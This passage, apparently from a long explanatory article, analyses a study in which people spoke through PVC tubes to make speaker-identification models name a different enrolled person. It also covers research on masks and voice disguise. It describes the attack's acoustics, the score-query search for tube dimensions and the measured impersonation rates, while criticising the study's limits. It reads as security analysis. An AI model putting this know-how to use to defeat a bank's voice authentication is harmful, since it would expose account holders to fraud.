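| 20 | 3,830 Hz | 36 | 105 Hz | 0.02 s |
| 30 | 5,744 Hz | 33 | 175 Hz | 0.01 s |

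The peaks become as wide as the gaps between them at about the 32nd harmonic, near 6,200 Hz. Below that frequency they stay separate, which covers the whole range of an ordinary telephone line and most of the 8,000 Hz that a system taking 16,000 samples per second can use.

This conclusion assumes that Q falls with the fourth root of i. Ahmed and colleagues also found it reasonable to let Q fall with the square root of i or with i itself. The peaks of this pipe would merge near 3,500 Hz with the square root and near 1,700 Hz with i itself. All three rules keep the peaks separate around the first formant, but they give different results for much of the range above it. An open end also reflects less sound as the wavelength approaches the tube's circumference. For a pipe 5.2 centimetres wide, the wavelength equals the circumference near 2,100 Hz, so the peaks probably become shallower as well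 as wider from about that frequency upward.

### Why a room with the same decay time is different

A reverberation time of 0.9 seconds would be ordinary for a large, bare living room. The width of any resonance in hertz is about 2.2 divided by its decay time in seconds, so the room's resonances, like the pipe's, are about 2.5 Hz wide. But the room has far more of them. The pipe has one every 191 Hz, because sound at these frequencies travels back and forth along one line. Sound in a room travels in three dimensions, and in a room of 50 cubic metres about 39 resonances overlap at any frequency near 1,000 Hz.

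A mel band near 1,000 Hz averages over about 1,500 of the room's resonances, so neighbouring bands have similar levels. The same band contains at most one of the pipe's peaks, so one band can be much stronger than the next. From about 2,400 Hz upwards, the mel bands are wider than the gaps between the pipe's peaks, so neighbouring bands differ less.

The pipe's decay also differs from a room's. The pipe takes 0.9 seconds to fall silent only at its lowest resonance. At 957 Hz it takes 0.12 seconds, and at 1,915 Hz only 0.05. A real room's reverberation time varies much less over this range, and the rooms that Ko and colleagues simulated absorb all frequencies equally. A developer who simulated a room with a reverberation time of 0.9 seconds would therefore add a long tail to the whole voice. The pipe adds a long tail only in a few narrow bands at low frequencies. Above them, it mostly produces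 a regular pattern of strong and weak frequencies. Training on simulated rooms gives a network few examples of that pattern.

### How well the formula matches real tubes

Ahmed and colleagues model a tube as a sum of band-pass filters, one for each harmonic. A common filter of this kind has the gain

|Hᵢ(f)| = 1 / √(1 + Qᵢ² · (f/fᵢ − fᵢ/f)²),

which is 1 at the resonance frequency and falls off faster the higher the Q. The tube's length and diameter determine all the filters, so a computer can predict what a given tube does to a recording.

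To check the predictions, Ahmed and colleagues hung tubes from loops inside a wooden box lined with sound-absorbing panels, so that the tubes would vibrate as little as possible. A phone played a three-second chirp, a tone that rises smoothly from 100 to 3,700 Hz, into one end of the tube, and a microphone recorded it at the other. The spectrum of the recording shows which frequencies the tube passes most strongly. For a pipe 40.6 centimetres long and 3.45 centimetres wide, the measured peaks lined up with the predicted resonances at multiples of 402 Hz.

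They then played VoxCeleb speech through the tubes and compared the recordings with the same speech passed through the computed filter. They used dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one waveform in time to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining distance. The distances were between 0.021 and 0.030 (the paper gives five values for six tubes). Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the model is realistic.

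The chirp test is the better evidence because it shows directly that real tubes have peaks where the formula predicts them. The distances are harder to interpret because the paper gives no distance between a tube recording and unfiltered speech for comparison, and because time warping discounts some differences in timing, which is where ringing would show. No chirp went above 3,700 Hz, so for systems that use the full 8,000 Hz, the model's predictions for the upper half of the range remain an extrapolation.

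Small errors in the predicted frequencies also matter more than they appear to on a plot, because the resonance peaks are narrow. Before adjustment, the formula missed the lowest resonance by about 1%, or 2 Hz for the 87-centimetre pipe, which is most of the peak's width. According to the gain formula, the predicted level of a voice component exactly on the real peak would then be more than 5 decibels too low. A temperature rise from 20 to 25 °C shifts all the resonances by 0.8%, and Ahmed and colleagues got different results on different days, which they attribute to temperature and humidity. The model thus predicts the general pattern of a tube's resonances well, but not the exact strength of a single component of the voice.

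The phone in these tests also could not react to the tube, as a live speaker's vocal folds may.

### What masks do to the sound

A face mask filters a voice much less than a tube does. Corey, Jones and Singer (2020), in *Acoustic effects of medical, cloth, and transparent face masks on speech signals*, tested masks on a head-shaped loudspeaker and on a live talker. The loudspeaker produces the same sound every time, so any change in the recording comes from the mask. All the masks weakened frequencies above 1,000 Hz, some types much more than others, and the effect was strongest directly in front of the mouth. According to a University of Illinois summary of the measurements, medical masks reduced the higher frequencies by around 5 decibels, and a scarf thin enough to see through had almost no effect.

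A five-decibel loss removes about two thirds of the sound energy, but it affects a broad range of frequencies and stays steady over time. Mean subtraction can therefore correct for most of it, except where very weak consonants are lost in background noise.

A surgical mask should hardly affect speaker recognition if the acoustic loss were all that mattered. Saeidi, Niemi and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Speaker Recognition For Speech Under Face Cover* with four women and four men in a soundproof studio in Helsinki. Each spoke without a covering, then wearing in turn a motorcycle helmet, a full-face rubber mask with holes for the eyes and mouth, a surgical mask, and a hood with a light scarf over the mouth and nose. Three microphones recorded them at once: a headset, one on the wall to their right and one behind them.

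The researchers built a template of each voice from read sentences, using about 25 seconds of speech on average. An i-vector system then had to identify who was speaking in a 2.5-second clip of spontaneous speech, choosing among the four speakers of the same gender. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Covering | Uncovered template, covered test | Covered template, uncovered test | Same covering in both |
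|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 95.2% |
| Surgical mask | 94.2% | 95.1% | 97.9% |
| Motorcycle helmet | 94.9% | 88.5% | 97.7% |
| Hood and scarf | 93.3% | 90.3% | 97.0% |
| Rubber mask | 88.6% | 90.3% | 97.1% |

The 94.2% figure is for people who enrol with a bare face and later wear a surgical mask. Later papers, including *Do face masks introduce bias in speech technologies?* (Loukina, Evanini and colleagues, 2020), have quoted 95.1% for this case, but in the original table that figure is for people who enrolled with the mask and then took it off. The difference hardly matters in practice. The system got about 36 of the 626 test pieces with surgical masks wrong, and would have got about 30 wrong at the error rate for uncovered speech.

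The rubber mask had a clearer effect, raising the share of wrong answers from 4.8% to 11.4%. The helmet made little difference to people who had enrolled without it, but when people enrolled wearing it and were tested without it, the share rose to 11.5%. Recognition was best when people wore the same covering both times, even better than with no covering. Saeidi and colleagues cannot explain this result. They point to the short test pieces and the small number of trials. With eight speakers, differences of two or three percentage points may be due to chance.

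The experiment was also easy in some respects. The system only had to choose among four people, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform at a bank with thousands of customers. The studio was also quiet, and the sound a mask removes matters most in noise. Saeidi and colleagues cite an earlier study that examined each speaker's scores separately and found that surgical masks harmed recognition considerably.

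They also trained a program to tell from speech which covering the person wore. It recognised the rubber mask 56% of the time and the hood and scarf 55%. It recognised the surgical mask only 17% of the time, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five answers, and mistook it for a bare face 41% of the time.

### Speaking differently behind a covering

In the Helsinki study, the surgical mask and the hood with scarf mainly changed frequencies above 1,000 Hz in one man's average spectrum, as absorption would. The helmet and the rubber mask also changed lower frequencies, perhaps partly because he spoke differently in them. A helmet holds the jaw, which limits how far the first formant can rise in open vowels such as "ah". Pressure on the lips affects sounds like "p" and "m", and people may raise their voices to make up for the muffling. Saeidi and colleagues suspect that the rubber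 mask did the most harm because it touches more of the face than the other coverings and makes people adjust their speech the most.

Separating the two effects requires measuring the covering without a live speaker, who would react to it. Saeidi, Huhtakallio and Alku (2016), in *Analysis of Face Mask Effect on Speaker Recognition*, measured the frequency responses of a helmet, a rubber mask, a surgical mask and a scarf in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb nearly all sound. They then cancelled each covering's response in the recordings before the system computed its features. This removes the differences caused by absorption and radiation, so any that remain must come from the speaker or from measurement error.

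Loukina and colleagues studied changes in speech on a larger scale, using data from an English test in Hong Kong. They compared 297 people who took it in surgical masks in early 2020 with 300 who had taken it without masks a few months before. All of them spoke into the same kind of headset. Of 88 acoustic measurements, 38 differed between the groups, and a program could tell masked from unmasked answers with 78% accuracy. This is much higher than the Helsinki program's accuracy with surgical masks, but Loukina's program had only two options to choose between and worked from answers up to a minute long.

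People with masks spoke in almost the same way as those without. They paused slightly more often, so the stretches between pauses were 0.2 seconds or 0.6 words shorter, but they spoke at the same rate. In an earlier study that Loukina and colleagues describe, 186 students took a mock exam with and without masks, and most thought the mask made them speak more slowly (92%) and more loudly (89%). Since Loukina and colleagues compared two different groups, some of the 38 acoustic differences may come from the people or the test sessions. Neither study measured speaker recognition, but both suggest that a surgical mask affects the sound more than the manner of speaking.

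### Noses, jaws and hands

Pinching the nostrils leaves the mouth uncovered but blocks the nose, through which "m" and "n" normally leave. The nasal passage then becomes a closed side branch of the vocal tract. During most other consonants and many vowels, the soft palate already closes off the nose, so pinching it changes little. Because the effect depends on the sound being spoken, mean subtraction cannot remove it.

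Staroniewicz (2021), in *Effect of deliberate and non-deliberate natural voice disguise on speaker recognition performance*, had eight women and eight men read Polish sentences in their normal voices and with various disguises. A Gaussian mixture model learned each normal voice from 20 to 30 seconds of speech, and the test used six sentences per person and disguise. The equal error rates differ widely:

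| Disguise | What mainly changes | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Slower speech | Timing | 7.3% |
| Lowered pitch | Source | 7.3% |
| Faster speech | Timing | 10.5% |
| Clenched jaws | Vocal tract | 14.7% |
| Pinched nostrils | Vocal tract | 16.9% |
| Whisper | Source | 38.3% |
| Raised pitch | Source | 58.3% |

Pinched nostrils produced more than twice the error of slower speech, the mildest change in the table. Whispering, which replaces the buzz of the vocal folds with the pitchless hiss of turbulent air, was far more damaging. With raised pitch the system did worse than guessing, so it often scored another person's voice as a closer match than the speaker's own. The system is much simpler than today's networks, and with 96 genuine trials per disguise each miss counts for a full percentage point, but the rough size of the differences is still informative.

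A hand over the mouth belongs to the same family as pinched nostrils in Staroniewicz's classification, which lists objects in or over the mouth among the disguises that deform the vocal tract. The experiment did not include it. A rough calculation gives an idea of the acoustics. A cupped hand encloses some air and leaves gaps between the fingers, like a bottle with a short neck. If V is the enclosed volume, A the area of the gaps and l their depth, the air resonates at

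f = (c / 2π) · √(A / (V · l)).

A hand cupped over the mouth resonates at about 550 Hz, in the range of the first formant, if it encloses 100 cubic centimetres of air and has gaps with a total area of 2 square centimetres and a depth of 2 centimetres. Halving the area of the gaps lowers the resonance to about 390 Hz. Unlike a pipe, the hand has only one resonance at low frequencies. Soft skin damps this resonance, and its frequency shifts whenever the fingers move. The hand also changes the resonances of the vocal tract, because the lips no longer open into free air, and it restricts the jaw. A recording of a person speaking behind a hand combines all of these effects, while a loudspeaker behind the same hand would reproduce only the acoustic ones.

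People can cause large errors without using any object. In *Age-Related Voice Disguise and its Impact on Speaker Verification Accuracy* (2016), González Hautamäki, Sahidullah and colleagues asked 60 Finnish speakers to sound much older or younger than they were. The researchers report that the equal error rate for women rose fivefold with an old voice and sixfold with a young one, and that the men disguised themselves even more successfully. When speakers tried to sound young, their average pitch rose.

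*Automatic speaker recognition with variation across vocal conditions* (Hughes, Wormald and colleagues, 2023) tested tightly controlled recordings that varied in voice quality, disguise and accent. Recognition was generally excellent when both recordings had the same vocal condition, except for whisper, but errors increased for some mismatched pairs. The Helsinki speakers showed the same pattern with their coverings, so one cannot tell from a high error rate alone whether the material of a mask or helmet caused the errors or the wearer's altered speech did.

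## What happened when people spoke through tubes

The coverings and disguises in the last section mostly kept a system from recognising the speaker. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a hollow object could make a system mistake a live speaker for one particular other person. The project began as a search for weaknesses in proprietary speaker identification systems, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Down the tubes*. The team noticed that the systems behaved unexpectedly when someone spoke through their hands or into a box. Shimaa Ahmed, the doctoral student who led the work, was working under COVID-19 quarantine at the time, so she tried the idea with paper towel tubes, and the team later used plastic pipes.

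### The assumed adversary

Ahmed and colleagues assume a system that admits people by voice alone, as a telephone bank might. A spoofing detector first checks that the speech is live. A closed-set identification model then matches the voice to one of the enrolled people, and the caller gets access to that person's account.

The adversary speaks live through the tube, so the usual signs of a loudspeaker or speech synthesiser are absent. Only sound reaches the system, so nobody sees the tube, and the adversary controls everything between their mouth and the microphone. They only have to know that the victim is enrolled and need no recording of the victim's voice, as they would to replay or clone it.

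Attackers do, however, need to be able to submit recordings to the model and read the scores it gives, though they don't need to see its parameters. This is a strong assumption, because a bank has no reason to show callers their scores and can limit the number of attempts. In simulation, 100 queries found only 46% of the people a speaker could impersonate with a tube, and 250 queries found 55%. The paper adds that attackers could manage without scores by trying every possible tube, which would take longer. It leaves an attack that works regardless of the model to future research.

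### Simulated tubes and 91 celebrity voices

Both models were trained on VoxCeleb. One is an x-vector network that takes audio at 8,000 samples per second, as a telephone line does, and classifies each recording as one of 250 speakers. The other is an ECAPA-TDNN from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain, which takes 16,000 samples per second and chooses among 7,205 speakers. Both reportedly identify the speaker correctly in 98% to 99% of ordinary test recordings. The enrolled speakers are the same people the models were trained on, unlike in a typical verification system.

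For the simulation, Ahmed and colleagues chose 45 women and 46 men, with 20 recordings of each that both models identified correctly. The simulated tube therefore caused any misidentification after filtering. For each target, a search program varied the dimensions of one simulated tube, or of two joined end to end, and kept the changes that raised the target's score.

On the ECAPA-TDNN model, a speaker could pass as 500 of the 7,205 identities on average, or 6.9%. On the x-vector model, the average was 137 of 250, or 54.8%.

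A speaker reached more people on the larger model, but they made up a smaller share of a much longer list. The models also differ in design, bandwidth and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of list length, and the difference in shares does not mean that the x-vector model is eight times as easy to fool. The share matters more to a person worried about their own account. On the larger model, about one speaker in fourteen could reach a given person. An attacker who would accept any account has hundreds of possible victims on that model.

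The success rate was 80% higher for targets of the speaker's own sex than for targets of the other sex. If the enrolled people were half men and half women, then of 500 people a speaker could impersonate, about 320 would be of the speaker's own sex and 180 of the other.

When the search used a different sentence from the same speaker, it reached different people, so a tube does not give a speaker one new voice that stays the same across sentences. The average of 500 therefore probably depends on how many sentences each speaker contributed, and more sentences might have added more names.

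### Six real pipes and a loudspeaker

Ahmed and colleagues bought six PVC pipes with dimensions in the range that had worked best in simulation. They used a phone to play 800 four-second recordings through each pipe into a microphone, and repeated this six times. The recordings came from 20 women and 20 men among the 91 speakers. With three-second pauses, the playback comes to about 56 hours, and the researchers cite running time as the main reason for not using all 91 speakers.

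The experiment tested which person the models identified when a given pipe altered the voice, and whether the computed filter for that pipe led to the same person. In the table, "filter" is the paper's count of successes with the computed filter, "pipe" is the count with the real pipe, and "both" is the number on which they agreed. The percentage is the share of the filter's successes that the pipe reproduced.

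| Pipe, from shortest to longest | x-vector: filter | x-vector: pipe | x-vector: both | ECAPA-TDNN: filter | ECAPA-TDNN: pipe | ECAPA-TDNN: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141 | 158 | 64 (45.4%) | 238 | 158 | 111 (46.6%) |
| 2 | 194 | 123 | 75 (38.7%) | 255 | 134 | 106 (41.6%) |
| 3 | 242 | 202 | 101 (41.7%) | 308 | 198 | 141 (45.8%) |
| 4 | 174 | 325 | 77 (44.3%) | 200 | 220 | 121 (60.5%) |
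| 5 | 167 | 190 | 95 (56.9%) | 351 | 210 | 146 (41.6%) |
| 6 | 108 | 176 | 63 (58.3%) | 185 | 179 | 114 (61.6%) |

Agreement thus ranged from 38.7% to 61.6%, with an average of 48%.

The paper describes these counts as false predictions, out of 800 per pipe, in the table heading but as impersonated targets in the text, so it is unclear what they measure. If they are false predictions, the ECAPA-TDNN model named the wrong person for 17% to 28% of the recordings, depending on the pipe, and the right person for the rest. If they are impersonated targets, several recordings of one speaker that led to the same wrong name may count only once, and the share of wrong answers could be much higher. According to the text, a speaker could impersonate up to five people on average with one pipe, but this matches the totals divided by 40 speakers on either reading. The table therefore does not show how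 often a pipe prevented the models from recognising the speaker.

The filter missed many of the real pipes' successes. Over all six pipes, it predicted 67% of them on the ECAPA-TDNN model but only 40% on the x-vector model. With pipe 4 on the x-vector model, the real pipe produced 325 successes and the filter predicted 174, but only 77 were in both sets. An adversary targeting a particular victim gains nothing from the unpredicted successes, but they are still wrong identifications for the operator.

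The table also has no row for the same phone and microphone without a pipe. In Chung, Huh and Mun's experiment, described earlier, re-recording VoxCeleb speech more than doubled a model's error rate without any tube, so the loudspeaker and microphone may account for some of the wrong names here. They are unlikely to account for all of them, because a loudspeaker alone would not often produce the names that the filter predicted, unless a given voice is most likely to be mistaken for the same people under almost any distortion.

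On average, 84% of the models' predictions were consistent when the recordings were repeated over six runs. The phone played identical files each time, so the inconsistency in the other 16% must come from changes in the air, the equipment or the surroundings. Predictions for a real pipe matched each other across runs far more often than they matched those for its computed filter, so most of the disagreement with the filter is probably due to simplifications in the model of the tube.

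The evidence for joined tubes is much thinner. Ahmed and colleagues 3D-printed three two-tube structures and report agreement rates of 66.6%, 50% and 100%. They don't give the counts, so these rates could come from as few as two or three cases each. They conclude that the two-tube attack works more than half the time, but three structures are too few to support that well. The thin evidence also affects the simulated results, because the averages of 500 and 137 people include those whom a speaker could impersonate only with two tubes.

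### Fourteen live speakers

A loudspeaker repeats a recording exactly, which a person cannot do. Ahmed and colleagues therefore recruited 14 people aged 18 to 30. (The paper's text gives seven men and seven women, but its results table and the conference slides list eight men and six women.) Each participant first read 50 sentences from a standard collection without a tube. The researchers then applied the computed filters of single tubes to these recordings. In this simulation, a participant could impersonate 163 of the 7,205 identities on average (2.3%), and 117 of the 250 on the smaller model (46.8%).

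The 163 is a third of what the celebrity voices reached on the same model. One likely reason is that the participants' simulation used only single tubes, but the voices, sentences and recordings also differed.

The participants then spoke the same 50 sentences through pipes 3, 4 and 6, trying to keep the same speaking style, which produced 2,100 live recordings. The paper reports that, on average across the 14 participants, 61.61% of the impersonations predicted by the filter also occurred in the live recordings. Individual averages ranged from 34.84% to 78.25%.

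The results for single pipes vary more. The averages were 54.9% for pipe 3, 62.4% for pipe 4 and 67.4% for pipe 6, but one man had 10% with pipe 3 while one woman had 80%. The women averaged 69.6% and the men 55.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

Each of the 42 figures, one per participant and pipe, equals a fraction with a denominator of 17 or less, such as 10 out of 17 (58.82%). Each figure is probably based on few predicted impersonations, so one match more or fewer would change it by about six percentage points or more. The small denominators also suggest that the researchers counted each celebrity once per pipe, no matter how many of the 50 sentences led to that name.

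Live speech agreed with the filter better than the loudspeaker did, which is surprising because live speech varies from one reading to the next, and that should lower the agreement. With the same three pipes, the loudspeaker's average agreement was 56.0% on the ECAPA-TDNN model and 48.1% on the x-vector model.

The difference may have to do with who was enrolled. The 40 celebrities were enrolled, so a model could still name them correctly when a pipe had less effect than predicted. The participants were not enrolled, so the models had to give some celebrity's name for them, with or without a tube. If a participant's unaltered voice already resembled one celebrity's, the model might give that name for the plain, filtered and live recordings, and the agreement would not be due to the tube. Ruling this out would require removing every name a participant received without a tube and recalculating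 the percentage.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried to improve the predictions by adjusting the filter to each participant's voice. They say this helped for most participants, and the percentage did rise for nine of the 14. It fell for the other five, in one case by 23 percentage points. The average dropped slightly, to 60.0%, so there is no sign that the adjustment helps overall.

### What the 61.61% measures

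Suppose the filter model predicts that a participant speaking the 50 sentences through a certain pipe will be mistaken for ten different celebrities. If the participant then speaks through the real pipe and is mistaken for six of those ten, the success rate is 60%. The calculation excludes the thousands of enrolled people who were not among the ten predicted.

The chance of passing as a person chosen beforehand is a different quantity, and on the larger model it is much lower. In simulation, a participant could reach 2.3% of that model's 7,205 identities. If 61.61% of these also worked with a live voice, the participant could pass as about 100 people, or 1.4%. The same calculation for the 250-speaker model gives about 72 people, or 29%. Both estimates are rough because they apply the result from three pipes to all single tubes and to both models. They also assume that the adversary can freely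 choose the tube and the sentence.

News reports blurred this distinction. The University of Wisconsin-Madison wrote that the attack worked for 60% of the voices in a test set of 91 speakers. Biometric Update's *Researchers reveal PVC pipe spoof threat to voice biometrics* repeated this as a 60% success rate in deceiving security systems. The 91 voices come from the simulation and the 61.61% comes from the 14 participants, and neither number is the rate at which anyone got past a security system. The paper contributes to the confusion by also claiming a 61% success rate on the recorded celebrity voices, which is the highest of the twelve agreement rates in the table above, not their average.

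For comparison, twelve of the participants tried to imitate celebrities without a tube. The researchers assigned each of them one to eight celebrities whom the tube attack had successfully impersonated. Participants watched videos of a celebrity until they felt confident, which took 5 to 20 minutes, and then made five attempts at the voice, speaking in their own words. They succeeded in 14 of 225 attempts, or 6.2%. Seven participants never succeeded, and two accounted for 11 of the 14 successes. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that participants could capture a celebrity's accent and pitch.

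The 6.2% for imitation and the 61.61% for the tube are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of attempts and the second seems to be a share of celebrities, each with up to 50 sentences in which to appear. Counted by celebrity, the imitators succeeded at least once with 8 of 45, or 18%. The tube still did much better, but the comparison favours it because the imitators' targets were all people the tube attack could reach. Nobody measured how well the participants could imitate the rest.

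### The chamber, the models and the missing replication

All the physical recordings took place in favourable conditions, with the pipe hung in the sound-absorbing box described earlier. The box kept the sound entering the pipe from reaching the microphone directly and shut out noise from neighbouring rooms. The researchers found it extremely difficult to match the measured resonances to the computed ones without the box, and they warn that an obstacle near the pipe's opening changes the filter. In an ordinary room, some of the voice would bypass the pipe, and echoes and noise would alter the rest. This would make it harder to predict whom a system will name, but it would not necessarily help the system recognise the speaker, because each disturbance takes the recording further from clean speech.

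The microphone's signal went to a computer rather than through a telephone call. One model worked at a telephone's sampling rate, but the paper reports no test with a mobile codec, which would also alter the signal.

The two model designs date from 2018 and 2020, and both models chose from a fixed set of known speakers. In verification, the altered voice would also have to score above a threshold for the person the adversary claims to be. The researchers did not report how often that would happen. They did find that the ECAPA-TDNN model's answers were less confident for tube recordings, so a system might be able to use low confidence to reject them.

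The published experiments included no commercial systems. In the university's account, Ahmed mentions banks and personal assistants such as Siri and says, "All of those are susceptible to attacks on speaker identification." The team's early trials with hands and boxes suggest this may be right, but the account gives no figures for them. Commercial systems may use different models and thresholds, as well as additional checks, so the results from two research models cannot be assumed to apply to them.

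Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also acknowledge the small number of speakers and the simple shapes of the tubes, and suggest that these two may have led them to underestimate the attack. More sentences and other tube shapes could increase the number of people the attack can reach in simulation, but they would not resolve the doubts about noise, telephone lines or thresholds.

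There seems to be no independent replication of the study, and no published test of speech through tubes on recognition models from 2025 or 2026. A conference abstract by Ahmed and colleagues in *The Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* (March 2024) repeats the original paper's summary. The closest later work, *Before the Mic* (2026), concerns a physical device for hiding a speaker's identity and does not repeat the tube experiments. Newer models make far fewer errors on VoxCeleb, and some were trained with many more codecs, noises and simulated rooms. It is not known whether that makes them less vulnerable to a tube, but running the existing tube recordings through a current model could begin to answer the question.

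## Why a tube changes the model's answer

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the models' errors mainly to pitch. They argue that a tube shifts the pitch a program would estimate from a recording, which makes the speech unlike the models' training recordings. Predictions become unreliable on unfamiliar speech, and speaker identification is sensitive to pitch, so the model names a different speaker. The researchers support this explanation with an experiment and a mathematical proof.

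### The pitch measurements

The researchers played VoxCeleb speech through three tubes of different lengths. They estimated the pitch of each recording before and after using CREPE, a neural network that tracks pitch, then fitted a linear regression to predict the difference from the tube's dimensions. Across 2,060 audio samples, the regression accounted for 55% of the variance in the pitch difference (R² = 0.552), and the p-values for the tube's dimensions were below 10⁻²⁵.

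This is good evidence that the estimated pitch shifts by different amounts in different tubes, but not of how large the shifts are. A tiny effect can have a tiny p-value in a large sample, and the paper doesn't report the shifts in hertz. The regression is also a weak test of how the shift depends on a tube's shape, because its three adjustable numbers (a constant and coefficients for length and diameter) are enough to match the average shift of three tubes exactly.

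More seriously, the regression contains no identification results. Ahmed and colleagues introduce the experiment as a study of how pitch shifts relate to changes in the model's answer, but they report only how tubes relate to pitch shifts. A tube might affect the pitch estimate and the model's answer through separate mechanisms.

### Why the shift is in the estimate

A linear filter that stays the same over time can only weaken, strengthen or delay the frequencies already in a sound. If someone holds a steady note at 120 Hz, the sound that leaves the tube still contains only 120 Hz and its multiples, so there is nothing at 191 Hz for the tube's resonance to strengthen.

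A program can still get the pitch wrong. Suppose a man speaks at 96 Hz through the 87-centimetre pipe, which resonates near 191, 383 and 574 Hz. His even harmonics, at 192, 384 and 576 Hz, nearly match these resonances, while his odd harmonics fall between them and come out roughly 30 decibels weaker. A pitch tracker may then report 192 Hz, an octave too high, although his vocal folds still vibrate 96 times a second. Ringing can also cause pitch errors, because the pipe keeps sounding at 191 Hz for a moment after the voice stops or changes pitch, and a short stretch of the recording may contain little else.

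A live speaker's vocal folds might react to the tube and really change pitch. That cannot explain the regression, because it used recordings.

### The proof in the appendix

The proof starts from a method for estimating pitch that McAulay and Quatieri published in 1990. The method finds the peaks in a short stretch of spectrum, with frequencies ωₗ and strengths Aₗ. It then gives each candidate pitch ω₀ a score:

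ρ(ω₀) = Σₖ Ã(kω₀) · [ Σₗ Aₗ · |sinc(ωₗ − kω₀)| − ½ Ã(kω₀) ].

Here k numbers the candidate's harmonics, and Ã is the smooth envelope that the vocal tract gives the spectrum. The sinc function is largest when a measured peak lies exactly on a harmonic, so a candidate scores well if its harmonics line up with strong peaks. The candidate with the highest score is the estimate.

Ahmed and colleagues represent the tube as a constraint that sets Aₗ to zero at every frequency between the resonances, and derive that the problem then amounts to maximising the same sum without the missing components. They state that Ω, the set of possible pitches for the original speech, is a subset of Ω_f, the set for the filtered speech, but conclude that some pitch belongs to Ω and not to Ω_f. These claims contradict each other, because every member of a subset also belongs to the larger set.

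Reversing the inclusion removes the contradiction and fits what we would expect from adding a constraint. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the tube may rule out a candidate pitch that wasn't the best one, in which case the estimate need not change.

Calling the tube a constraint is also a problem, because the strengths Aₗ are measurements, not inputs the method can adjust. Weakening some of them changes the candidates' scores without ruling any candidate out. The winning candidate may change, as in the example of the man at 96 Hz, or stay the same. The argument therefore supports only the claim that a tube can shift the pitch estimate, not that it will. It also concerns a different estimator from CREPE, which produced the measurements.

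### What the two models receive

Neither model receives a pitch estimate. The x-vector network comes from *FoolHD* (Shamsabadi, Teixeira et al., 2020), a study of digital attacks on speaker identification. For each 25-millisecond frame, it receives 29 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients and the logarithm of the frame's energy. The system subtracts the mean over a sliding window and discards quiet frames. *ECAPA-TDNN Embeddings for Speaker Diarization* (Dawalatabad, Ravanelli et al., 2021) describes SpeechBrain's training recipe for ECAPA-TDNN, which uses 80 logarithmic mel energies and subtracts each band's mean over the recording segment.

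These features describe the spectral envelope, the broad distribution of energy over frequency, more directly than pitch. How much pitch information they contain differs between the models. Below about 1,200 Hz, ECAPA-TDNN's 80 bands are narrower than the gaps between the harmonics of a 120 Hz voice, so the network can detect individual harmonics. The x-vector model's 29 coefficients can only separate peaks that are at least about 150 mels apart, or around 230 Hz near 1,000 Hz, so they can't separate most of that voice's harmonics. A tube still misled the x-vector model easily, which is hard to explain by pitch alone.

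The rival explanation is that the tube alters the spectral envelope and smears it over time. Mean subtraction removes any constant change, so a change in the average envelope cannot be the cause. For this explanation to hold, the tube's effect must vary from frame to frame.

The tube's effect on a voice varies with pitch because its resonances are narrow. Suppose a woman's pitch rises from 191 to 201 Hz, which is less than a semitone. Once the sound has settled, her lowest harmonic comes through the 87-centimetre pipe about 17 decibels weaker, although it has hardly moved on the mel scale. Her higher harmonics cross other resonance peaks at other moments. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove these changes in level, so the network receives a pattern that neither her vocal tract nor an ordinary microphone would produce.

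The pipe also distorts speech by ringing. Its lowest resonance keeps sounding for many frames, so energy from one speech sound spills into the next. With the x-vector model, the ringing might also keep some frames that would otherwise count as silence above the energy threshold.

Pitch also matters, because it determines which harmonics fall on which peaks. This changes the levels in the mel bands whether or not a pitch tracker would make a mistake.

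The x-vector's coarse features also limit the envelope explanation, because they resolve the 87-centimetre pipe's separate peaks only up to about 700 Hz. Above that, they capture some unevenness from neighbouring peaks but not the full pattern.

In the simulations, tubes worked best when their lowest resonance was at or below 400 Hz and their quality factor was at least 50. Ahmed and colleagues see this as support for the pitch explanation, because average adult pitch falls in that range, at 85 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 260 Hz for women. They add that low frequencies carry more information in speech. However, a tube with a low resonance also has more peaks in the formant range. The 87-centimetre pipe has 20 peaks below 4,000 Hz, while a tube whose lowest resonance is at 900 Hz has four. High quality factors make the peaks narrower and the ringing longer. Both explanations therefore predict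 this result.

### How unfamiliar the tube was

Neither network's known training included anything like a tube. Shamsabadi and colleagues first trained theirs on 7,323 speakers, with simulated rooms and MUSAN noise. They then adapted it to the 250 speakers for another 100 passes through the data, without augmentation. This stage may have made the network less tolerant of unfamiliar channels, but they did not test that.

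Dawalatabad and colleagues added room effects and noise to the training audio, blanked out short stretches of sound, and applied filters that remove random frequency bands. These filters leave most of the spectrum untouched, whereas a tube weakens everything between its peaks. They also changed the playback speed by up to 5% in either direction, a limit they chose to avoid altering the speaker's characteristics much. The network was therefore trained on pitch changes of up to 6 Hz for a voice at 120 Hz, and only larger shifts would be new to it. The model that Ahmed and colleagues downloaded may have been trained slightly differently. SpeechBrain's *Speaker Verification with ECAPA-TDNN embeddings on Voxceleb* (2021) lists an equal error rate of 0.80% for the released model, while Dawalatabad and colleagues report 0.69%.

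### Every recording gets a name

A speaker whom a closed-set model fails to recognise receives someone else's name, as Anna received Ben's. If zᵢ is the model's score for speaker i, the x-vector model computes the probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σₙ e^(zₙ)

and names the speaker for whom it is highest. This is the softmax function. The probabilities always add up to 1, and none is set aside for an unknown voice.

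In a closed set, the model must return an enrolled person's name, but this does not explain which name it returns. Ahmed and colleagues' search drew on 96 resonance frequencies and 20 quality factors, or 1,920 combinations. Applied to the 50 sentences of one live participant, these would give 96,000 altered recordings. Even if the search tried only a tenth of them, random names would have covered almost three quarters of the 7,205 people enrolled in the larger model, but a participant reached only 163 on average.

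The altered recordings must therefore lead to the same names repeatedly. Perhaps tubes can move a given voice in only a few directions. Or perhaps the model tends to match odd-sounding speech to certain enrolled speakers, for instance because their training recordings were unusually hollow or echoing. If so, the same names should come up for many different speakers.

### How similar the recordings were to the victims

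Ahmed and colleagues also compared embeddings for the successful attacks with real pipes. They measured the cosine between each tube recording and recordings of its victim, and between the tube recording and those of randomly selected other speakers. The averages were:

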